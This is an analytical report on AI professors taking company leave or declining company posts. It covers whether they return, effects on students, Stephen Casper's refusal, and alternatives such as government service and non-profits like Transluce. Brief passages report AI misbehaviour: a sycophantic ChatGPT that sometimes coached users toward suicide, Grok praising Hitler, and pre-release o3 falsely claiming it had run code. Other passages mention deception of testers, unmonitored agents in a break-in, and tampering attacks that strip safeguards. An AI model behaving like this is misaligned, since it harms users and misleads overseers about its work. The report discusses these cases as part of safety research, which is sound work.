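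| Aleksander Madry | MIT | OpenAI | Left the company; return to MIT unclear |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Still on leave |
| Sam Bowman | NYU | Anthropic | Still on leave |

Six cases are far too few to estimate how often professors return, and this report includes these six because they are well known. At least two of them don't fit neatly into "came back" or "left". Barak is teaching again while still working at OpenAI. Madry has left OpenAI, but it is not clear whether he has returned to teaching.

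Less famous people return too. In a comment on the Daily Nous blog's list *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), David Kinney wrote that he had worked on responsible AI as a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024, alongside his jobs at Yale and then Washington University in St. Louis. Douglas Finkbeiner, Harvard's new adviser on generative AI, came back after a year with Anthropic. Professors who mean to return probably choose short stays, so these cases don't show that short stays bring people back.

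### Who left in 2026

In July 2026 Laura Bratton reported for The Information that AI companies were hiring professors at a faster rate. The Information's weekend newsletter of 11 July credits her with the report and mentions professors of computer science, economics and "even philosophy". The fullest public account of her report is a Chinese summary by 张, which covers the computer scientists. The table combines that summary with other sources.

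| Professor | University | Company | Terms | Safety work at the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI | Leave | Yes |
| Harvey Lederman | UT Austin | Anthropic | Leave from Austin; teaches at NYU | Yes |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bo Li | Illinois | Meta | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic | Leave | No, pretraining |
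| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | Leave | Unclear |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Anthropic | Leave | No, economics |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia | Anthropic | Leave | No, economics |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago | Google | Leave | No, economics |

Only Tsimerman and Lederman definitely went to do safety research. Lederman, a philosopher, announced that he would work on "alignment and character" at Anthropic, according to Daily Nous. He was already on leave from UT Austin and teaching at NYU. He plans to keep teaching at NYU, but will not teach at Austin. NYU's own alignment researcher, Sam Bowman, is also at Anthropic, on long-term leave from the university.

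Koyejo and Li are harder to classify. Both have studied how far people can trust AI systems. DecodingTrust, which they co-wrote with others in 2023, tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxic output, leaks of private data and weakness against attacks. Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at Berkeley, was another co-author, and according to a June report linked from the page that carries 张's article, she was joining Meta too. All three are safety researchers on a broad definition. But Koyejo joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's most advanced models, and someone hired from a safety background can end up doing other work, as Madry did.

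Nelson's is the clearest example of a prominent departure that had little to do with safety. He stepped down as chair of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences for what the university called industrial leave, and Anthropic confirmed that he had joined its pretraining team, according to *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. When Nelson moved from Harvard to Berkeley, The Harvard Crimson described his research as designing algorithms for large datasets. Jain had worked on reinforcement learning for small open models before joining Google DeepMind. The physicist Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July, is not known for safety research either.

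Most of the departing professors were therefore not safety researchers, and a count of all departures would greatly exaggerate the effect on AI safety. But safety groups are small, so losing one alignment researcher may end a department's teaching of alignment, even though a department with 40 computer scientists can lose two of them and still offer nearly every course.

Safety research can suffer even when the researchers who leave universities work on other topics. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries that the flow of talent to companies with closed models will weaken Western open-source AI. University safety researchers depend heavily on open models because they can retrain these models and look inside them. Koyejo advised the Stanford student who developed the open model Marin 32B.

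### Will they come back?

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expected most colleagues who had used academic leave to join AI laboratories to stay in industry. According to 张's summary, Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which professors learn things in industry that nobody on campus knows, then come back and teach them, but he doubted that this would continue. He said that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to give them up to work again with graduate students who had very little equipment.

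This is one man's forecast, but he works in a department that has lost several people and presumably talks to them. The forecast also fits Andrew Moore's 2018 figures for Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, which got back between a third and a half of the people it lost to industry. Those figures probably include people who resigned outright, who are less likely to return than people on leave. But companies have since become much richer, and the gap in computing power between them and universities has widened a lot, so Gonzalez's "most" does not look pessimistic.

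His argument applies better to some professors than to others. Someone who trains the largest models cannot continue that work at a university. A theorist loses less by returning to one, and the one clear return in the table of earlier leaves was by a theorist. A safety researcher who studies unreleased models is in much the same position as Nelson, while one who proves theorems or experiments on open models is closer to Aaronson.

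Whether leave helps the university depends on what the professors would have done without it, so even a good forecast of returns would not settle the question. Suppose ten professors ask for two years' leave and four eventually come back. If six would have resigned after a refusal, the university ends up with four professors either way. By granting the leave, it lost two years of teaching from the four who would have stayed, and gained only whatever they learned at the company. If eight would have resigned, the leave kept two professors it would otherwise have lost. Department heads have to guess how many would resign, and they probably guess too high, since a professor who wants leave has an incentive to seem ready to quit.

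### Gofman and Jin on what students lose

The best statistical evidence on what happens to students comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), which examines whether students founded fewer AI start-ups after AI professors left their university for industry.

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors and checked 4,086 profiles for a move to a company. They found 211 professors at North American universities who had joined a company or founded one between 2004 and 2018. The yearly number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in both 2017 and 2018. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 professors, all of them tenured. Google and DeepMind together hired 22, more than any other employer.

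They calculated the share of AI faculty who left each year at 84 universities. They used the business database Crunchbase to identify 504 people who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. Their statistical model compares each university with itself over time and adjusts for changes in the ranking of its computer science department and for trends that affected all universities.

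When more tenured professors left four to six years before a class graduated, the class produced fewer founders, and those founders raised less money. A rise of one standard deviation in the departure rate was associated with about 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million per company. A university with 28 AI professors would see a rise that large if it lost just one tenured professor in those three years.

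The 5% fall in founders is small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced about two AI founders every three years, so it would produce roughly one fewer every 30 years. Stanford, which produced 125 in nine years, would produce about two fewer every three years. The 20% fall in funding deserves more caution because it is surprisingly large for the loss of one professor in 28.

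Gofman and Jin make a decent case that the departures caused the decline. Other information technology start-ups by graduates of the same universities showed no such fall, though one would expect them to if the university or its city were in general trouble. The effect was concentrated among students with master's degrees and doctorates, and it was strongest when the professors who left worked on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) or came from a top-ten department. This fits their explanation that students missed out on advanced knowledge that few others could teach. But universities did not lose professors at random, and a department in decline might lose both its best teachers and its most ambitious students.

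Gofman and Jin tested the second possibility, that departures put good applicants off, by checking whether fewer winners of prestigious fellowships enrolled as doctoral students afterwards. They identified 424 such winners and found no sign of a fall. This is somewhat reassuring for a university, but Gofman and Jin suggest that applicants may not know a professor has gone, especially if the professor keeps a university affiliation. A student could therefore accept a place to work with someone who is on leave.

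### Why a leave may differ

The study does not measure the effect of a leave. Of the 211 professors, 141 left completely and 70 kept a university affiliation, but Gofman and Jin count both groups as departures, dated from the start of the company job. Some of the 70 will have been on leave, and others will have divided the week between the two jobs, as Yann LeCun did. A university would need a separate estimate for these 70, which the study does not provide.

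Professors' departures in the three years before students graduated had no clear effect on the number of founders, probably because those students had already learned something from the professor. A one-year leave should therefore do little harm to this kind of learning, though a doctoral student in the middle of a thesis could still suffer badly. A three-year leave could do more harm, because a student who began a two-year master's degree at Berkeley in autumn 2024 would have graduated without taking a course from Anca Dragan, just as if she had resigned.

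A long leave may be worse than a resignation in one way, because the department can usually hire only temporary staff while it holds the post open. After a resignation, it can try to hire a permanent successor, who may be teaching within a year or two. Gofman and Jin's figures may therefore understate the harm from leaves when the professor never returns, and overstate the harm from short ones.

Start-ups are also an odd measure of success for safety students, most of whom want to do research or work on policy. The mechanism could still apply to them, because few people can teach alignment well now, just as few could teach deep learning well around 2012. Losing a professor still seems to have mattered in the period Gofman and Jin studied, even though good online courses and free software were available for part of it.

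### What universities do to keep people

Universities cannot outbid companies on salary, and industry increasingly attracts younger researchers, according to the Becker Friedman Institute study. Offering leave does not help universities recruit researchers who never took a university post.

Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (March 2026) argues that universities should not try to compete on pay. According to daily.dev's summary, it proposes that they instead build AI in the public interest, spread salaries more evenly, and offer intellectual freedom that companies cannot match. Its example of public-interest AI is Apertus, Switzerland's open language model. The article also cites research showing that teams produce more influential science than individual stars do. That may be true of discoveries, but Gofman and Jin's results suggest that students lose something when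 a star leaves. Fairer pay might keep a junior researcher who is struggling with rent in San Francisco, but it is unlikely to keep somebody with an offer of several million dollars.

Chairs and other honours are popular, partly because donors like to pay for them. Toronto gave Roger Grosse a five-year chair in 2024, and he still has his university post, but he already held both jobs when he received it. Leadership posts do not seem to do much to keep people at universities. Nelson gave up the chairmanship of one of the world's best computer science departments. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an Anthropic trustee, began his term as director of Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in July 2026, according to Social Science Space (2026), and by August he had left to become an executive at the company. Running a department is mostly administration, though, and a research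 chair that frees a professor from that work might be more effective.

More computing power addresses the complaint Gonzalez made. Kothari and colleagues equate the entire ten-year budget of the new computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin to a few weeks of one large company's spending. Someone who wants to train the next Claude or Gemini will not return for that, but it could be enough for a safety researcher who wants to run experiments on open models without waiting months for processors. Nobody seems to have compared departures before and after a university bought a large cluster, so whether it changes anybody's decision is a guess.

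The evidence for split posts is better, although it consists of individual cases. Luke Zettlemoyer turned down Google but accepted part-time offers that let him stay at the University of Washington, and Barak returned to teaching once Harvard let him divide his time, though he might have come back anyway. Fewer companies may be willing to share a professor now. Anasse Bari of NYU told Fortune that such arrangements had declined because of the competition for talent, while other professors had noticed no change. Stanford is reluctant to share its faculty, and a professor there who wants to work on unreleased models may have to choose between leave and resignation.

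Some people are trying to make open research more attractive instead. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants academics to concentrate on work that anyone can read, in response to the secrecy of the leading AI companies. He told The Information in June 2026 that open research should survive for "defend-democracy reasons". This may appeal to safety researchers more than to most, because a warning protects fewer people if nobody outside the company can read it. But a professor who thinks the main dangers will first appear in unreleased models could care just as much about openness and still leave for a company.

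Extending a leave is the cheapest option because the university saves the salary, and it also avoids an argument. California's rules allow repeated renewals, and Dragan appears to have had several. An extension keeps the professor's name on the department's website and leaves a return possible. It also lets everyone put off deciding whether the professor will come back, while the professor's ties to students and colleagues weaken. To settle the question sooner, a department could ask for a return date after the second year and offer a part-time post to anyone who cannot give one. Universities could also use their existing records to publish how many of their professors on company leave return, and after how long. This would help other departments decide whether to grant a third year.

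## Academics who decline company posts

In May 2026 Stephen Casper wrote on social media that he would never work for a Big Tech company. Casper, a computer scientist, finished his PhD at MIT that year and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard. He repeats the promise on his official Harvard Kennedy School page and adds that he has never signed a non-disparagement agreement. With 61 papers and about 5,000 citations, he would be a plausible hire, so he is probably giving up job opportunities.

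### Casper's reasons

Casper told Tiku that a friend who works on Capitol Hill prompted the post by claiming that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. This is one person's secondhand impression, but others have noticed something similar. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) argues that Congress needs its own independent experts so it can rely less on industry briefings and fellows. There is a lot to advise on, since state legislators had already introduced 1,346 AI bills that year.

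Casper worries most about people who have not taken a company job but might. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that "most of the people on this floor" had some idea of a future at Anthropic, and that even knowing companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and recommend. His claim is very hard to test because there is no record of the papers that hopeful students never start, whereas the policy papers that Brad Carson says companies blocked at least exist. If Casper is right, the effect should be greatest on junior researchers, who have most of their careers ahead of them.

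The effect of job prospects probably also depends on the subject, and they may distort advice about regulation more than technical research. When hiring students, Anthropic's safety team would value the discovery of a new way around Claude's safeguards, but not a recommendation, like Casper's, to tax AI companies so that they have less money to move fast.

Academics can remove a conflict of interest by selling their shares in a company, but they have no equivalent way to give up the hope of a job there. A public promise not to take one is about the closest they can get. Nobody can enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing, and while it stands a legislator has less reason to wonder whether Casper is being polite to a future employer. He can also criticise any AI company without showing it the text first. By contrast, when Joe Carlsmith moved from a philanthropic funder to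 Anthropic, he shared his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, although he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

Casper admits that his independence has a limit. He told Tiku he would be open to money from Anthropic or another AI company if it reached him through a third party, because federal funding for science has become uncertain. He said an AI researcher can't realistically be "a fish who doesn't want to swim in water".

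His views on risk also make company jobs less attractive to him than they are to many safety researchers. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, he said he worries more about the companies and countries that control powerful AI than about AI systems escaping control. He thinks people who join a company to make AI safe understand why a system that pursues its goals very effectively is dangerous, but don't apply that reasoning to their employer.

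He also expects most serious failures to be foreseeable. His examples include a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that it sometimes coached them towards suicide, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, praising Hitler. He said researchers understood both problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them. Even excellent safeguards at one company may achieve little if others don't copy them. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with protections that Casper considers superb. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later. People have since used open models to make sexual fakes of real people on a huge scale.

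Casper would go further and halt research on making superhuman systems do what their creators want. He compares the effect of this research to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because steam power had become cheaper. If safety work halved the risk of each new system and companies responded by releasing three times as many, the total risk would rise by half. He finds this plausible but offers no measurements. The argument also applies to alignment research at universities, so it is not specific to company jobs. Someone who values alignment research would have to reject this argument but could still accept his point about job prospects.

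### The "Silicon Tower"

Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, also decided against working for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they worry less about how a job offer affects a researcher's judgement than about expertise gathering in the companies. Friends and colleagues have left both of their universities for these companies, which the two call the "Silicon Tower". They argue that knowledge of AI brings power, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

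They point out that people inside the companies also have better tools. The median researcher at OpenAI gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for every day of human labour, using models months ahead of those available to the public. Professors have weaker agents, so the gap in knowledge could keep growing.

These facts are also a strong reason to take a company job. Chandar and Frazier remain available to the public because they refused, but they know less than they might have. Their two refusals hardly change the overall concentration of expertise, though they may matter more in a small field. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, told Tiku that there is no "endless bench" of experts who know the technology deeply and have the public's trust.

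Academics who decline company posts give up more in some subjects than in others. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent, but that watching an employer redesign its whole workflow can. Chandar has used payroll records to study AI's effect on young workers, so he may lose little by staying at a university. A researcher who wants to know whether an unreleased model deceives its testers has no comparable source of data outside the company.

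### What outsiders cannot study

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists several kinds of research that benefit massively from inside access. One is testing a new model for the specific dangers described in a company's safety policy. Another is building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it and test remedies. A third is scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. An academic can do some of this work with open models, but may end up studying problems the newest systems no longer have and missing their current ones.

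This objection became stronger in November 2026. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI now think it would be unsafe to release the strongest models they have built. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, outside researchers might never see the most dangerous systems, rather than seeing them some months late.

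People inside the companies also make decisions about safety, such as which tests to run and when to stop them. If everyone who shares Casper's worries refuses to join, people who worry less will make those decisions.

A company job guarantees neither access to models nor influence. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. According to the article, though, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Scott Aaronson's watermark didn't depend on special access to a model, and OpenAI never used it. It would be safer for researchers considering a company post for its models to get the access in writing first.

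The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, so no outside academic could have studied them beforehand. A safety researcher on staff might have persuaded it to run its monitors on those tests, whereas an outsider could only criticise the omission later. But this was also the kind of failure Casper describes, since OpenAI already had the monitors and had seen warning signs.

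### Leave for government service

A professor can also take leave to work for a government. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, became a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A university programme called Scholars in Service helped make his leave possible (Stanford Impact Labs, *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*, 2024). Stanford therefore supports leave for government work, but Stefano Ermon has said that the university dislikes sharing its professors with companies.

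The institute was a new body within the Department of Commerce. It planned to test current and future models with the companies that built them, and to develop common standards for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how people could misuse it. Companies had more or less been making up their own procedures. Reich joined the institute's leadership and was responsible for bringing in views from universities, non-profits and other groups outside industry.

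A technical researcher at a government AI institute might see a model before its release without owning shares in the company or needing its permission to criticise it later. Casper has done something similar as a research resident at Britain's AI Security Institute. But Reich stressed that the American institute was not a regulator. It needed the companies' cooperation, and he acknowledged that most of the technical experts worked for the companies. Unlike an employee, who can study a model throughout its training, a government tester sees only what the company agrees to show.

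Government jobs are also less secure than they look. Lawfare's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* describes a reported decision by the Trump administration to fire all probationary employees at the agency that housed the institute. Most probationary employees are recent hires, and a new institute has many of them. A tenured professor on leave can return to the university, but the government work can end suddenly if the government's priorities change.

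Critics may question a government adviser's independence too. Ben Buchanan took leave from Georgetown University to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports a complaint that arrangements like his let wealthy donors' preferences influence policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it.

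For doctoral students, government leave is no better than company leave, since their adviser is just as absent.

### Working on models from a university

Students do best if their professor stays on campus and studies models from there. According to the LaCross AI Institute at the University of Virginia, Anthropic offers academics model credits, funding, mentorship and chances to collaborate. A professor who accepts credits keeps her students and doesn't become an employee subject to publication review. But credits normally give her only a released model's answers, and the company can stop providing credits.

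Academics who decline company posts are held back less by money than by lack of access to unreleased models, which no grant will buy. Parekh estimates that a 36-hour research run inside a leading company uses about 31 million tokens, roughly ten times what a $200-a-month subscription allows in that time. At the highest list prices, the run would cost about $1,250. A hundred runs would cost $125,000, which is a lot for one professor but within reach of a good grant.

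A professor with enough processors can examine and change everything in an open model. Harvard's Kempner Institute gives selected faculty members up to 64 processors for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 processor-hours. The 350,000 processors that Meta said it would buy in 2024 could do that much computing in about eight minutes. The award is far too small to train a leading model but enough for many experiments on existing ones.

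Casper's research suits this approach unusually well. He studies tampering attacks, in which someone alters a model's internal workings or trains it further on harmful material to remove its safeguards, and he tries to build safeguards that survive them. The problem is most urgent for open models, because anybody can tamper with them, and he can study those models from a university. He therefore gives up much less by refusing company jobs than would a researcher who studies how dangerous behavior arises while a company is training its newest model. He told Shapira that if the field could make open models about ten times more resistant to tampering, he might leave technical research and work entirely on governance.

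### Non-profits and their donors

Some professors set up their own organisations. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT founded Transluce in 2024, a non-profit laboratory that builds open tools for examining AI systems. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often produced false claims that it had run code, which it had no means of doing. Transluce had gained access to an unreleased model and published an embarrassing result from outside the company, which is much of what a safety researcher hopes for from a company post.

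A non-profit can hire full-time engineers for projects that would not make a good doctoral thesis. But Transluce depended on OpenAI for early access to o3 and could not delay the model's release. Running a non-profit laboratory also doesn't leave a professor much more time for students than working at a company does, although the University of California's rules on leave treat running one more favourably than a company job.

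Non-profits need donors, and in AI safety many donors have ties to the companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much safety research, has grown too close to AI companies. The Schneier on Security article on the AI brain drain warns that rich universities may also turn to the billionaires who back big tech. The Kempner Institute, whose processors are open to faculty across Harvard, was founded with a gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

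A third party between the company and the researcher helps, because Anthropic could not easily cancel an independent foundation's grant to punish Casper for a critical paper. But if most of the foundation's wealth were in Anthropic shares, a law that sharply reduced the company's value would also reduce the money available for grants, including grants to people who had argued for the law. Even if the foundation never mentioned this, a researcher could work it out, just as a student can work out which papers might put off a future employer.
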